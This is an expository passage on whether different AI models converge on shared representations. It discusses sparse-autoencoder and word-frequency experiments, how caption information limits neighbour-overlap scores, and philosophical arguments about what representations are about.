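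Several experiments support parts of the model. The paper used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation as a combination of a few features from a large set, to extract candidate attributes from many models. Agreement across models was usually higher for these features than for the original representations. Subtracting each model's average vector and scaling every vector to length one also consistently increased agreement. Agreement among language models and text-embedding models was higher for common words than for rare ones. The drop matched noise proportional to one over the square root of word frequency, which is how estimation error normally shrinks with more data.

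The frequency result suggests one reason why similarity increases with capability. Stronger models usually learn from more data, so their representations contain less noise. More data removes only the disagreement caused by noise, since differences in weights and attribute vectors come from the architecture and training. On this account, the models' kernels would become more similar up to a point, but not equal.

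### When images and captions carry different information

Differences between the inputs also limit agreement, as Huh and colleagues' test with shortened captions suggested. This limit can be low even for perfect models. Suppose that 1,024 images fall into 16 categories of 64, and that each caption states only the category. A perfect text model gives all 64 captions in a category the same vector, so each caption's ten nearest neighbours are an arbitrary ten of the other 63. A perfect image model also finds each image's ten nearest neighbours within the category, but uses the details of the images to choose them. On average, the two sets share 10/63 of their members, an overlap of about 0.16.

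Real captions contain more information than those in this example, and real models are not perfect. But the example shows that the highest score in the 2024 study could mean either that the models learned everything their inputs have in common or that their representations share little more than a rough sorting into topics. To tell which, an experimenter would need to estimate the highest score that the captions allow.

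Training a model to match images with captions, as CLIP was trained, can also reward it for representing the information they share. That would explain why CLIP's representations were more similar to those of language models than other vision models' were, and why further training on image labels alone reduced the similarity.

### Low scores and rising scores

A low score refutes a convergence theorem only if the models meet the theorem's assumptions. The models in these comparisons mostly don't, because of their training objectives and because captions omit information. A score of 0.16 therefore doesn't contradict the contrastive or deep linear theorems. The low scores do count against the broader claim that today's capable models already share one representation.

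Rising scores are equally limited as evidence for exact convergence. In the example with 16 categories, the overlap rises from 0.01 to 0.16 as a text model improves from random to perfect, and then it stops. A study that covered only the rise would find overlap increasing steadily with capability and no sign of the limit. The straight line in the 2024 data must also end, because its horizontal axis measures how well a model predicts text, and text is partly unpredictable. The overlap may still be far below 1 when models reach the limit of prediction.

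The score may also be too weak to establish the conclusion. Neighbour overlap between the two contrastive learners with different losses would rise to 1, although their kernels never become equal. And since each score is the best of many combinations of layers, a rise can mean that only one layer of a large model matches well. The deep linear theorem makes the much stronger prediction that every hidden layer has the same kernel.

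### What a similarity score leaves open about content

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even if two models had identical kernels, this would not settle what their representations are about. In the philosophy of mind, a representation is a state with content, such as a thought about a dog, and philosophers usually require more than a correlation with dogs for a state to be about dogs.

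Landau and Keren rely on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in 1987. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, but also whenever a certain pattern of light reaches the sensor, and sometimes when a horse appears in poor light. If the content of the state is whatever causes it, the state means "dog or horse in poor light", and the system never makes a mistake about the horse. Correlation alone is not enough to say that the state represents a dog and that the horse is an error.

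On one influential view, a state represents dogs because its function is to guide behaviour towards dogs, and evolution or learning shaped it for that function. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning can supply the function, so a trained network's states could represent things in this sense. Establishing what a state represents would then require finding out how later parts of the network use it and how it contributes to success or failure at a task. A kernel doesn't contain this information, because it records only which inputs a model treats as similar.

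Huh and colleagues prove their theorem for an idealised contrastive world, and they note that an "event" in it can be either the state of the world at some moment or just an index of the observations with no physical meaning. The proof is the same in both cases. Equal kernels therefore show that two models have learned the same co-occurrence statistics, but the proof gives no further reason to think those statistics describe what lies behind the observations.

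Landau and Keren also treat the findings of Gröger and colleagues as a practical form of Fodor's problem, because larger models offer more chances for accidental similarity. This connection is weaker, since calibration corrects for agreement that would occur even if the inputs were unrelated, while Fodor's problem concerns states that are reliably linked to several things at once. Even a calibrated score of 1 would not solve Fodor's problem.

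The objection doesn't affect the modest version of the Platonic hypothesis, which Landau and Keren distinguish from the metaphysical one. Models could converge on a shared statistical model of their data whether or not their states have content in the philosophical sense. The modest version concerns only relations between representations, so proofs and measurements of those relations are the right kind of evidence for it.
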